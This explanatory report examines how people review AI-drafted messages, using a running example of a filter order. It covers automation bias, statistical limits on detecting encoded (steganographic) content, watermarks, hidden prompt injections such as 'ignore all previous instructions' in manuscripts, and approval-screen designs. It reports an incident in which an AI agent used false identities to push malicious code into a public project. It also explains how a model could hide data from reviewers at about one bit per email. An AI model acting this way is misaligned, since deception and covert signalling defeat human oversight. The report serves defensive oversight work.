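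Early trainees had a median confidence of 3 out of 5 in the wrong estimates, compared with 4 in the right ones. Among advanced trainees, the median was 1 for wrong estimates and 5 for right ones. The early trainees' mild doubt did not protect them from the wrong estimates, perhaps because they had no firm answer of their own to use instead. With only ten people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the groups is large.

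Experience protected the advanced trainees almost completely, but the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The trainees' wrong suggestions may have been easier to spot. Those risk estimates were at least 33 percentage points off, which someone who knew the subject could easily recognise as absurd. A wrong rating for a real and possibly ambiguous image may be much harder to reject.

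A draft that changed the price to €81 would conflict with a number the buyer of the filters knows. But the request did not mention renewal or standard terms, so the buyer may never have thought about them. On those points, the AI's suggestion may be the only answer available.

Reviewers can also overlook what the AI leaves unmarked. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A note that asks the buyer to "please confirm the delivery date" could likewise draw attention to the date and away from the renewal.

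Knowing that advice comes from an AI may not help much. The same review describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. In another, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned less accurately when an AI gave them wrong suggestions. Every physician in that trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

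Reviewers can also be too reluctant to accept advice. In a trial of 50 physicians that the review describes, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access may have gained so little because they could not tell when GPT-4 was right, but the trial did not test this.

### Judging honesty and checking claims

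People are bad at judging honesty, so a reviewer who assesses a persuasive message by deciding whether its writer is honest may often be wrong. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of true statements.

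For a reviewer, that would be a catch rate of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. People who sorted genuine emails from phishing emails had a d′ of 1.0 to 1.2. If 2% of drafts were bad and a reviewer judged them only as well as people judge lies, about 1.7% of approved drafts would still be bad, and the reviewer would reject 39% of the good drafts.

Most of those studies involved human speakers, and the judges could see or hear some of them. A message from an AI has no voice or face to study. Honesty is also the wrong thing to look for, because an AI can make a false claim by mistake, and a message can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is true.

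Outside the laboratory, people rarely catch lies by watching the liar. In 2002, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie. Most said they had realised it only after learning the truth from other people, physical evidence or a later confession.

A reviewer can work in the same way, one claim at a time. The buyer's note contains two claims, and the draft contains a new term:

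- **Quarterly renewal.** The request does not mention it, so it is an extra term whether or not the AI's reasons for it are good.
- **The price is locked in.** The buyer can look in the supplier's offer for any promise about later prices. If there is none, the claim has no support there.
- **Two other enquiries today.** Nothing in front of the buyer can settle this. The buyer could ask the supplier, who has an interest in saying yes.

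The last claim may be impossible to verify, but the buyer doesn't need to. Competition for the filters might justify accepting the offer quickly, but it doesn't justify ordering more filters every three months. Asking whether a claim would justify the extra term if true takes less work than investigating the claim, and the buyer doesn't have to judge anyone's honesty.

This method works less well when the message contains a conclusion that the reviewer could not have reached alone. The review of clinical reasoning suggests that AI assistance helps most when people can check it easily, such as by looking at a flagged area of an image, while checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The review presents this as a hypothesis, but it also fits short messages. A buyer can quickly check a delivery date, but a lawyer could need an hour to check a one-line assurance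 that the supplier's liability clause is "standard for the industry".

### A harmful change that people refused

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the best recent example of people resisting a persuasive AI. Published by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, it describes a safety test in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It used false identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused the change.

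Reuters (2026) identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student looking for projects to improve his CV. He posted a public warning that the change was malicious, and the agent disputed it in detail. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether his accusation was unfair. He checked his suspicion with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the change.

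The arguments did affect Demir, but he could also check the code itself. A second look could confirm that it was malicious, however convincing its defenders were. He also mistook the agent for a human because it was "clearly lying", but this didn't affect his judgment of the code.

Neither Demir nor the maintainer knew that a test was under way, so the extra care people take when researchers are watching can't explain their success. But one refusal can't establish a catch rate. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs and no evidence that they caused real-world harm, but it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

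The maintainer also had help that most reviewers lack, because the proposed change was public and a stranger could object before anyone accepted it. The buyer may be the only person who reads an email to a filter supplier before it is sent.

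## Can any reader detect content encoded in ordinary wording?

A reviewer who suspects that code is malicious can settle the question by looking again, but a second look can't settle whether ordinary wording carries encoded content. For example, the choice between "delivered on 12 May" and "delivery 12 May" could carry a meaning that only the AI and the recipient know how to read.

The statistical theory of hypothesis testing sets an exact limit on how well any reader can detect encoded content. The limit depends only on how often each possible message appears with and without a code, so it is the same for a buyer, a team of linguists and a computer program.

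### The most that any reader can catch

Suppose we have two very long lists of drafts written for the same request, one of ordinary drafts and one of drafts with encoded content. Let O(x) be the share of ordinary drafts that have the exact wording x, and E(x) the share of encoded drafts that do. O and E are probability distributions over messages.

The *total variation distance* between them, D, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of messages. In symbols,

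D = max |E(A) − O(A)| = ½ Σ |E(x) − O(x)|,

where the maximum is over every possible set of messages A, and the sum is over every possible wording x. The ½ is there because a surplus on some wordings always comes with an equal shortfall on others, and the sum counts both. D is 0 if the two lists have the same mix of wordings, and 1 if no wording appears in both.

A reader who approves some messages and rejects others has, in effect, chosen a set A to reject. The catch rate *c* is then E(A), and the false alarm rate *f* is O(A). The gap between them is E(A) − O(A), which by definition cannot be larger than D:

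c − f ≤ D.

A reader who sometimes rejects a wording and sometimes approves it is averaging over several such sets, and the average gap can't exceed the largest gap among them.

Here is an invented case in which D is 0.1.

| Wording of the delivery date | Ordinary drafts | Encoded drafts |
|---|---|---|
| "delivered on 12 May" | 50% | 45% |
| "delivery on 12 May" | 30% | 27% |
| "for delivery on 12 May" | 15% | 13% |
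| "to arrive on 12 May" | 5% | 15% |

The best rule is to reject only "to arrive on 12 May", which catches 15% of the encoded drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of the ordinary ones. No rule with 5% false alarms can catch more than 15% at this distance. Rejecting "for delivery on 12 May" as well would raise the catch rate to 28% and the false alarm rate to 20%, so the gap between them would shrink from ten points to eight.

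Even a reader who achieved that maximum would offer little protection. If 20 of 1,000 drafts were encoded, the reader would stop 3 of them along with 49 harmless drafts. About 1.8% of the approved messages would be encoded, compared with 2% of all the drafts.

Recent papers apply this standard mathematics to the related problem of telling AI-written essays from human ones. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers a university that limits each student's risk of a false accusation to 1%. If even one student's writing is within 0.05 of the AI's, no detector that sees only the essay can catch more than 6% of AI-written essays.

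According to *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), if the two kinds of text are equally common, the best possible reader is wrong ½(1 − D) of the time, where D is the distance between them. That is 50% at a distance of 0, the same as a coin toss, and 45% at a distance of 0.1. Perfect detection requires a distance of 1, which means that neither source could produce any text that the other might.

More training, more time or a stronger AI model can bring a reader closer to this ceiling but can't raise it. The ceiling is much higher for an extra term, because a faithful draft of the filter order would almost never contain "renewing quarterly". People miss that phrase through inattention, but they may miss a code because the message doesn't contain the evidence needed to detect it.

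### A mark that only the key reveals

Developers already put one harmless kind of encoded content into AI text. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets someone with a secret key identify the text later. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) describes a scheme in which no efficient program without the key can tell marked text from the model's usual output, even if it chooses the prompts. The distance between the two kinds of text may not be 0, but nobody without the key could find the difference with a practical amount of computing.

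According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million replies from Google's Gemini chatbot, some with a watermark and some without. Users did not notice a difference in quality or usefulness. They were not looking for a watermark, so the result is weak evidence about what a suspicious reader could find, but it shows that text read by many people can carry a watermark without becoming noticeably worse.

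Someone with the key can often identify a watermark from a single text. This is consistent with the limit, because the key gives the reader more information than the text alone. Marked and unmarked messages that look the same without the key may be easy to tell apart with it. A reviewer of a restricted AI's drafts has no key and may not know that one exists.

### Reading many messages together

A difference too small to see in one message may show up across many. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if the two distributions differ at all, the distance between whole collections of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. Garland's rule of thumb, which follows from this work, is that the number of independent texts needed for reliable detection is proportional to 1/D², where D is the distance between the two distributions. That is on the order of 100 messages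 at a distance of 0.1 and 10,000 at 0.01.

In the table's example, the phrase "to arrive on 12 May" would appear about 5 times in 100 ordinary drafts and about 15 times in 100 encoded ones. A reader who flagged every set of 100 drafts in which the phrase appeared 10 or more times would catch about 94% of the encoded sets and wrongly flag about 3% of the ordinary ones. With only a single draft to check, the same reader could catch only 15% of encoded drafts.

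*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a watermark that is too weak to reliably identify any single text but strong enough to estimate what share of a large set of texts carries it.

Pooling messages has three weaknesses for a reviewer. It cannot reveal a code if coded and ordinary messages have identical distributions, however many messages there are. It works poorly if the AI uses the code in only one message out of a hundred, because the ordinary messages dilute the difference. And by the time a pattern is clear, the reviewer has already approved most of the messages that formed it.

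The reader also has to know how often each wording appears in ordinary drafts. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody can know this for language models. (*Steganography* is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.) Their argument concerns the reasoning that models write out before they answer. To collect a sample of innocent reasoning, researchers would first have to know which examples were innocent, which is what they are trying to find out. Normal output also varies between models, so a sample from one may be a poor guide to another.

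Emails have the same problem. If a software update made "to arrive on" more common in the AI's drafts, counting phrases would produce a false alarm. Most real reviewers would therefore do much worse than the theoretical maximum, which assumes that the reader knows both distributions exactly.

### How much a short message can carry

Information theory measures capacity in *bits*. One bit can distinguish two possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number. If the AI can only choose among 16 fixed replies, its choice carries at most 4 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

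Free text leaves far more room for encoded content. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon estimated how much by asking a person to guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson one letter at a time. When the person knew the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Predictable letters carry little information, and from the pattern of guesses Shannon estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, or roughly 1.

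Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, had four language models play essentially Shannon's guessing game on web pages. With about 100 characters of context, the entropy estimates were within Shannon's bounds, but they kept decreasing slowly as the context grew to around 10,000 characters.

At 1 bit per character, a 300-character message could carry about 300 bits. Shannon's bounds would put the range at 180 to 390 bits.

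| What the AI may choose | Most that the choice can carry |
|---|---|
| One of two phrases | 1 bit |
| One of 16 fixed replies | 4 bits |
| One of 1,000 acceptable wordings | about 10 bits |
| Any English text of 300 characters | about 300 bits |

For comparison, a 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits.

The 300 bits are the information in the whole text, including what it openly says. The AI has much less freedom when it writes an email that has to accept 40 filters at €18 each for delivery on 12 May. If the buyer would approve any of 1,000 ways of writing that acceptance, the choice among them carries about 10 bits, enough for a three-digit number. Earlier emails in the thread reduce that freedom further because they make the reply more predictable.

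An AI's writing habits lower the figure further. If an AI normally writes "delivered on" in 99 drafts out of 100 and "delivery" in the other one, choosing between them at those same frequencies would convey only about 0.08 bits per draft on average. The AI could send a full bit by using both equally often, but someone who compared enough drafts would notice the change.

A language model that is free to choose its subject can accidentally leak a secret through that choice. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it or hint at it, and asked for a piece of writing on any subject. A model then had to decide which of two pieces went with a given word. For stories of about 450 words, it was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The secret word never appeared in the stories, but a model whose word was "violin"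 might write about a stringed instrument.

For jokes of about 12 words, the score fell to between 46% and 55%, which is what guessing would produce. The jokes were too conventional to reveal anything. One model told the same joke about atoms for 11 of its 15 secret words. Five-paragraph essays of about 380 words also gave scores near 50% for most of the models, so length was not the only reason. A writer has more freedom in a story, where the setting, characters and events are open, than in a school essay or a stock joke.

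This is encouraging for short business emails, which are also conventional. But the models in the experiment had no shared code and were trying not to reveal the word. A sender and recipient who share a code need much less room to hide a message.

In April 1775, lanterns in the steeple of a Boston church signaled to watchers across the river which way British troops were leaving the city. One lantern meant by land, and two meant by water. The signal carried a single bit, and the watchers could use it because the arrangement they had made beforehand supplied all the detail.

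A single bit in the filter order could likewise signal to the supplier's pricing software whether the buyer would accept a higher price next time. If the price then rose by €2 a filter, the next order of 40 would cost €80 more. At one bit per email, an AI that sent 50 emails a week could pass on a card number in a little over a week. Keeping a message short limits how much an AI can hide in it, but only removing every choice from the message would prevent hidden content completely. Safeguards such as fixed replies and rewording are based on this idea.

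### A code needs a recipient who can read it

Encoded content has no effect on a recipient who doesn't know the code. If the supplier's sales clerk reads "delivered on 12 May" without knowing the code, the clerk notes the delivery date and sends the filters. Anwar and colleagues base their definition of steganography on this point. They reason that a sender hides content to achieve something, so the content's value must eventually appear in what the recipient does.

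They propose to measure that value by comparing two readers of similar ability, one who can decode the message and one who cannot. The *steganographic gap* is

(recipient's gain from the message) − (other reader's gain from the message).

Suppose the supplier's pricing software predicts whether the buyer would pay more. Its accuracy rises from 50% without the email to 90% with it, while the accuracy of similar software from another company rises only from 50% to 55%. The supplier's software improves by 35 percentage points more (40 − 5), which suggests that it extracted information from the email that an outsider could not.

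This method can reveal a code even when the wording looks ordinary. Its main drawback for human review is that a recipient has to act on the message, or on a test copy of it, before there is anything to measure. The organisation also has to guess which decision the code might affect, since a test of pricing would not reveal a signal about delivery.

The risk depends heavily on the kind of recipient. A human recipient has to learn the code before using it, and a clerk at a filter company has probably had no contact with the AI outside the emails that the buyer approved. The most likely exception is a person who helped to set up the AI. Even that person may take hours to act and may have to explain the decision to colleagues.

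A machine recipient may not need to agree on a code with the sender beforehand, because it could run on the same model and have learned the same associations between words. It could also act within seconds, before anyone could ask why. Holtzman and West found that models can read one another's accidental leaks. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 matched stories by the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 to their secret words 87% of the time, while DeepSeek matched its own stories 78% of the time. They did not formally test human readers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person would have noticed.

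Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that language models can pass information to other models in text where people notice nothing unusual, although Anwar and colleagues describe the signs of this ability as early.

A buyer therefore has less reason to worry about codes when they know a person will read the email than when it goes straight to another company's AI. But the buyer may not know who or what will read it, since an email to a named sales clerk may pass through an AI assistant first.

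### Invisible text is a different problem

Some hidden instructions escape a reviewer only because the screen does not show them. The text may be white on a white background, in tiny type, or made of characters that a program reads but a screen leaves blank. As with encoded content, the reviewer sees an innocent message, but a reviewer can find invisible text by checking the file's raw characters, without knowing any secret code.

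The best-known examples come from science. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI systems in their manuscripts. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such manuscripts on a public preprint site. Most of the instructions told an AI to give a positive review or recommend acceptance. Three supplied an outline of the review, with four strengths to praise and some minor weaknesses to mention.

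Lin calls 18 a lower bound, because authors could hide an instruction during journal review and delete it before making the paper public. The instructions could affect a review only if the reviewer gave the paper to an AI. Even then, in Lin's own tests, they did not change the output when the user had explicitly asked the AI for criticism.

Lin recommends comparing the text that a program extracts from a file with the text that it recognises in a picture of the page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are invisible to a human reader. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes an automated tool for finding concealed instructions and tests it on the 18 manuscripts, CVs and other documents from the web. The tool found at least part of the concealed instruction in every affected document and flagged nothing in the clean ones. Many of the test documents came from searches for well-known phrases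 such as "ignore all previous instructions", so less obvious wording might be harder to find.

The same comparison would find nothing in an email that used "delivered on 12 May" as a signal, because the phrase is identical in the file and on the screen, and it belongs in the message. Removing invisible text is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and leaves the reviewer and the recipient with the same words. However, the recipient may be able to read more in those words than the reviewer can.

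### What a clean inspection is worth

A theoretical limit on what readers can detect is not evidence of what AI systems actually do. A code is useful only if the AI uses it, the recipient can read it and the wording can vary enough to carry it. An ordinary email to a filter supplier may meet none of these conditions. Suspicion alone doesn't help a reviewer either, because a buyer who rejects "delivered on 12 May" as a possible signal has no better reason to trust "delivery 12 May".

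The objection is right that the limit is not evidence of hidden codes. But finding nothing in an inspection is hardly any evidence that a draft is free of them. Suppose a buyer believes there is a 10% chance that a draft contains encoded content. If the distance is 0.1 and the best possible reader with a 5% false-alarm rate finds nothing wrong, the chance falls only to about 9%. If the distance is 0, it stays at 10%.

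Detection programs can likewise prove that two kinds of text differ, but not that they are the same. Garland points out that a program's success puts a minimum on the distance between the two kinds. If it classifies 60% of texts correctly when both kinds are equally common, the distance must be at least 0.2. A program that does no better than chance doesn't establish a maximum, because a better program might succeed.

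Reading an AI's messages cannot assure a reviewer that it is not using a code. That assurance has to come from other evidence, such as tests of the AI or a record of what recipients did after receiving the messages.

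## What should the reviewer be shown, and in what form should the message come?

An approval screen can make extra terms and forbidden actions easier to catch by showing the reviewer the original request, the contents of any attachment and what the action will do. No screen can reveal a code that looks like ordinary wording. An organisation can also restrict what the AI is able to write, so that some kinds of bad content never reach the reviewer.

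### Four approval screens

The most direct evidence on screen design comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which compared four screens. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer saw one of the screens and made 12 decisions, 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe, meaning they would break a restriction the user had set at the start.

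In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice rows. A reviewer who sees only the final request cannot know this.

The screens differed in how much they showed:

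- The *conventional prompt* gave a short description of the action.
- The *exact arguments* screen added the precise details of the action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The *full history* screen added the user's original restriction and a list of every earlier step in time order.
- The *stated consequence* screen had the same facts as the full history, but organised them around a statement of what the action would do, with links to the steps that supported it.

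In the invoice scenario, the reviewer saw a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement did not identify this as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
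| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Full history | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Stated consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

From the first screen to the last, the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% and the false alarm rate from 8% to 14%. Greater suspicion alone doesn't explain the change, because these rates correspond to a rise in d′, a measure of how well reviewers told problem messages from harmless ones, from about 1.3 to 1.8. Reviewers also understood the requests better, answering 82% of the comprehension questions correctly with the last screen, up from 57% with the first.

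Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Compared with the first screen, the last had 37 fewer unsafe approvals, and the screen that introduced the full history already had 27 fewer.

The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. Stating it lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between people, scenarios and tasks. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so there may have been no benefit. Reviewers did seem to decide about five seconds faster with the statement than with the full history. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

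The volunteers were not professional reviewers, and only 20 people used each screen. They also saw far more unsafe requests than most reviewers would, which probably kept them more alert. If their error rates still held for 1,000 requests of which 20 were unsafe, reviewers using the conventional prompt would approve 11 unsafe requests and block about 82 safe ones. With the last screen, they would approve about 5 unsafe requests and block about 139 safe ones. At the median speeds, reviewing all 1,000 would take about 9.2 hours with the last screen and 4.5 hours with the conventional prompt.

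### Four things to put on the screen

The researchers had designed the last screen around four principles, which also suit a short email:

- **Show the original request.** The buyer of the filters should see "40 filters at €18 each, delivery 12 May" word for word beside the draft, because people often fail to compare a text with something they merely remember.
- **Show exactly what the software will send.** This includes the final text, the full address and any attachments. If any of it changes after approval, the buyer has to approve it again.
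- **State the effect.** For example: "This orders 40 filters for €720 and repeats the order every three months, at €2,880 a year."
- **Let the reviewer check each claim.** The price should link to the supplier's offer, and "standard terms" should link to the terms. If the software can't find them, the screen should report that they are missing instead of leaving a blank.

If the restricted AI writes the statement of effect, it can leave out the renewal there too. The study's design instead took the facts for the statement from an independent record of what the agent had done. In a separate test, the software that kept this record flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. The volunteers saw only accurate statements, so the study didn't measure how often people would catch a wrong one. The researchers warn that a confident but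 wrong statement could itself cause automation bias.

A reviewer needs to see the original request as well as a plain description of the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval prompts on people from outside the software industry. The prompts named the data, recipient or amount involved, but the 34 people who had to approve or reject every action still allowed 40% of those that went beyond the assigned task. Twelve of them approved $12 of travel insurance that the task had not called for. Some may have been glad to have it, so these approvals were not necessarily all oversights. But a reviewer can't tell from "$12 travel insurance", though it is accurate, that nobody requested the purchase.

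### Highlighting doubtful passages

Software can also mark the passages that most need checking. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people take a quiz about an invented company using AI-written answers. Many of these answers contained errors, and participants could check them against the company's documents.

| Display | Quiz answers correct |
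|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| One colour for all doubtful sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with written explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, but the small differences between them could be due to chance. Participants ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it produced no measurable gain over colours alone. They also opened the documents less often with it, about 9 times per 20 answers compared with 12. The evidence for that difference is weak, but a possible reason is that some people read the explanation instead of the source.

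The software that chose the highlights was unusually accurate because it used the same AI model that had written the material. In a final round, the researchers deliberately mislabelled half of the answers. Participants got 79% of the questions right when the answers were mislabelled and 90% when they were labelled correctly. The two sets had different questions, so the wrong labels may not explain the whole gap.

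Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested highlights on 24 professional translators correcting machine translations. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, such as a reversed statement or a changed number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than those without. Yet most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them a distraction. An organisation that judged such a tool by its reviewers' opinions might drop it even though it worked.

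Highlighting is especially promising for catching omissions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which researchers at the consulting firm Accenture wrote company summaries from ChatGPT's drafts. There were 140 participants, according to Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024). One version of the draft marked likely errors in orange and listed, in blue below the text, anything from the prompt that the draft had left out.

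Participants who saw these marks found 54% of the omissions, compared with 17% for those who saw a plain draft. A third group, which also saw purple marks on text that was probably correct, found 48% of the omissions but took 43% to 61% longer than the group without marks. Marking only errors and omissions did not significantly slow people down. Accenture had developed the tool. People helped to place the highlights, so an automatic version might do worse.

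The same idea would work for the filter order. If the draft left out the delivery date, a line below the draft could read "In the request but not in the draft: delivery 12 May". The software would need access to the request to produce that line.

Highlighting may also lead a reviewer to skip unmarked text, which can still contain errors. *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) reports that highlights helped bilingual readers find reversed meanings in translations, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". But some participants worried that relying on the highlights would make them less aware of errors elsewhere.

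### Faster checking and false confidence

A display can make people faster and more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only half the users in those cases noticed.

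The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 65% of the wrong answers with the checklist, 52% with the citations and 39% with the flowchart. The ranking is tentative because the tasks differed between the summaries and the checklist took the longest to use. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart helps people see that the steps are sensible, but not that the agent carried one out badly.

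For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a fuller display and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its work. When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record.

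The display may have caused some of this false confidence by putting a green tick beside every requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even if the record was wrong. For the filter order, a tick beside "matches request" would be dangerous if the AI that wrote the draft had also supplied it.

People may like a display for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) asked 208 people to rate several ways of displaying scores for how well an AI's answer matched its source. Participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase and said it made the answer easier to check. Showing the scores also raised their trust in the AI, although about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. The researchers did not measure how many errors people caught.

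### Checking the filter order clause by clause

A reviewer can do much of this work without special software, by using the request as a checklist:

1. Read the request before the draft, and list what it asks for.
2. Split the draft into separate claims and commitments.
3. Look for each part of the draft in the request, and mark it as requested, changed or added.
4. Look for each item of the request in the draft, and mark any absent item as missing.
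5. Open every document that the draft refers to.

For the filter order, the third step gives these results:

| Part of the draft | Matching part of the request | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| "We accept your offer" | "Accept the offer" | Requested |
| "40 filters" | "40 filters" | Requested |
| "at €18 each" | "at €18 each" | Requested |
| "delivered on 12 May" | "delivery 12 May" | Requested |
| "on your standard terms" | None | Added |
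| "renewing quarterly" | None | Added |

Nothing is missing from this draft. If it had stated that the filters would be "dispatched on 12 May", the buyer would mark the date as changed. If it had given no date, the buyer would find the omission at the fourth step.

The draft refers to two of the supplier's documents, its offer and its standard terms. The offer shows whether €18 is the right price, and it may also show that the supplier made it on those terms. If so, deleting "on your standard terms" from the reply might not free the buyer from them, and the buyer would have to read the terms or negotiate different ones. If the buyer orders from this supplier often, someone can read the terms once and keep the approved version, so that later reviewers only have to check that the current terms match it.

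If the buyer decides a quarterly order would be useful, a simple rule is to add the term to the request before approving the draft. The buyer then has to write "renew this order every quarter" as an instruction, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than leaving two words at the end of a sentence. It also helps to finish marking the draft before reading any note from the AI that argues for it.

There seems to be no published test of this exact procedure on short emails, but related tasks give some support for it. Briakou and colleagues had bilingual readers compare sentences with their translations and classify each difference as "added" or "changed". Those who also saw highlights were more accurate and agreed with one another more often. In the test with reversed meanings, readers often missed the reversals completely but usually noticed added phrases, though some rated the additions as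 minor. The researchers suggest that readers noticed the additions because of an unexpected difference in length. "Renewing quarterly" adds little length, so the buyer shouldn't rely on that clue.

A list of specific faults to look for can help even experts. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who assessed AI answers about scholarly papers rarely noticed invented citation details on their own. One noticed only because the AI had got the expert's own name wrong. When the researchers supplied a list of possible errors, five experts found invented citation details.

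The procedure can't reveal encoded content. It also takes effort, and a tired reviewer could write "requested" six times without looking. Asking the reviewer to copy the matching words from the request, as in the table, makes that harder, because the request has no words that match "renewing quarterly".

### Restricting the form of the message

An organisation can reduce the reviewer's work by limiting what the AI may write. Researchers seem to have published little on how such limits affect how often reviewers catch hidden instructions or extra terms, so the main argument for each limit is that it makes certain messages impossible.

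*Fixed replies* are the strictest option. People write a few complete messages in advance, such as an acceptance, a refusal and a request for more time, and the AI only chooses among them. It can't add a term, an instruction or an argument, and a lawyer can read each reply carefully once instead of having a busy reviewer read it hundreds of times. However, the AI can't answer a question nobody foresaw, such as whether delivery on 13 May would be acceptable. It can still choose the wrong reply, and its choice can carry a small signal, as can the timing of the message if the AI controls it. A bad phrase in a fixed reply would affect every message that used it.

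*Fields with allowed values* leave the AI a little more freedom. It fills in a quantity, a price and a delivery date, and ordinary software turns them into a sentence. The AI can't add "on your standard terms" because there is no field for it, and it can't propose a renewal if the only allowed value for renewal is "none". Software can also compare each field with the request, which is much easier than comparing free text. However, someone has to design the form, and it won't work well for unusual orders, such as one with two delivery dates. Wrong values can still get through if the limits are loose. For example, a form that accepts any price up to €100 would accept €81 in place of €18. The AI could also encode a little over two bits of content in a choice among five delivery dates. Adding a box for free-text comments would bring back the problems that the fields removed.

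A rule that sends the question back to a person may protect very little. In Yan's study, participants who wrote rules in advance could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions outside the task, they approved 133 of 199, or 67%. So for a buyer who never wants automatic renewals, "never" is a better setting than "ask".

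A *length limit* prevents long arguments, leaves less room for encoded content and lets the reviewer read every word. But it does little to stop extra terms, which can be very short. "We accept 40 filters at €18, delivery 12 May, your standard terms, renewing quarterly" is 14 words long and contains both unwanted additions, the standard terms and the quarterly renewal. A limit can also cause useful explanations and conditions to be left out, as when a prescription loses the words "as needed", and it may encourage references to other documents.

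With *plain characters only*, the software should remove formatting, invisible characters and letters from other alphabets that look like ordinary ones before the reviewer reads the message. This removes instructions that the screen would not display, and it has little downside for a simple order. A very strict version that allows only basic ASCII characters can be a nuisance. ASCII has no euro sign, so the price would become "EUR 18", and people's names would lose their accents. The software would not remove visible extra terms, persuasive claims or codes in the choice of words.

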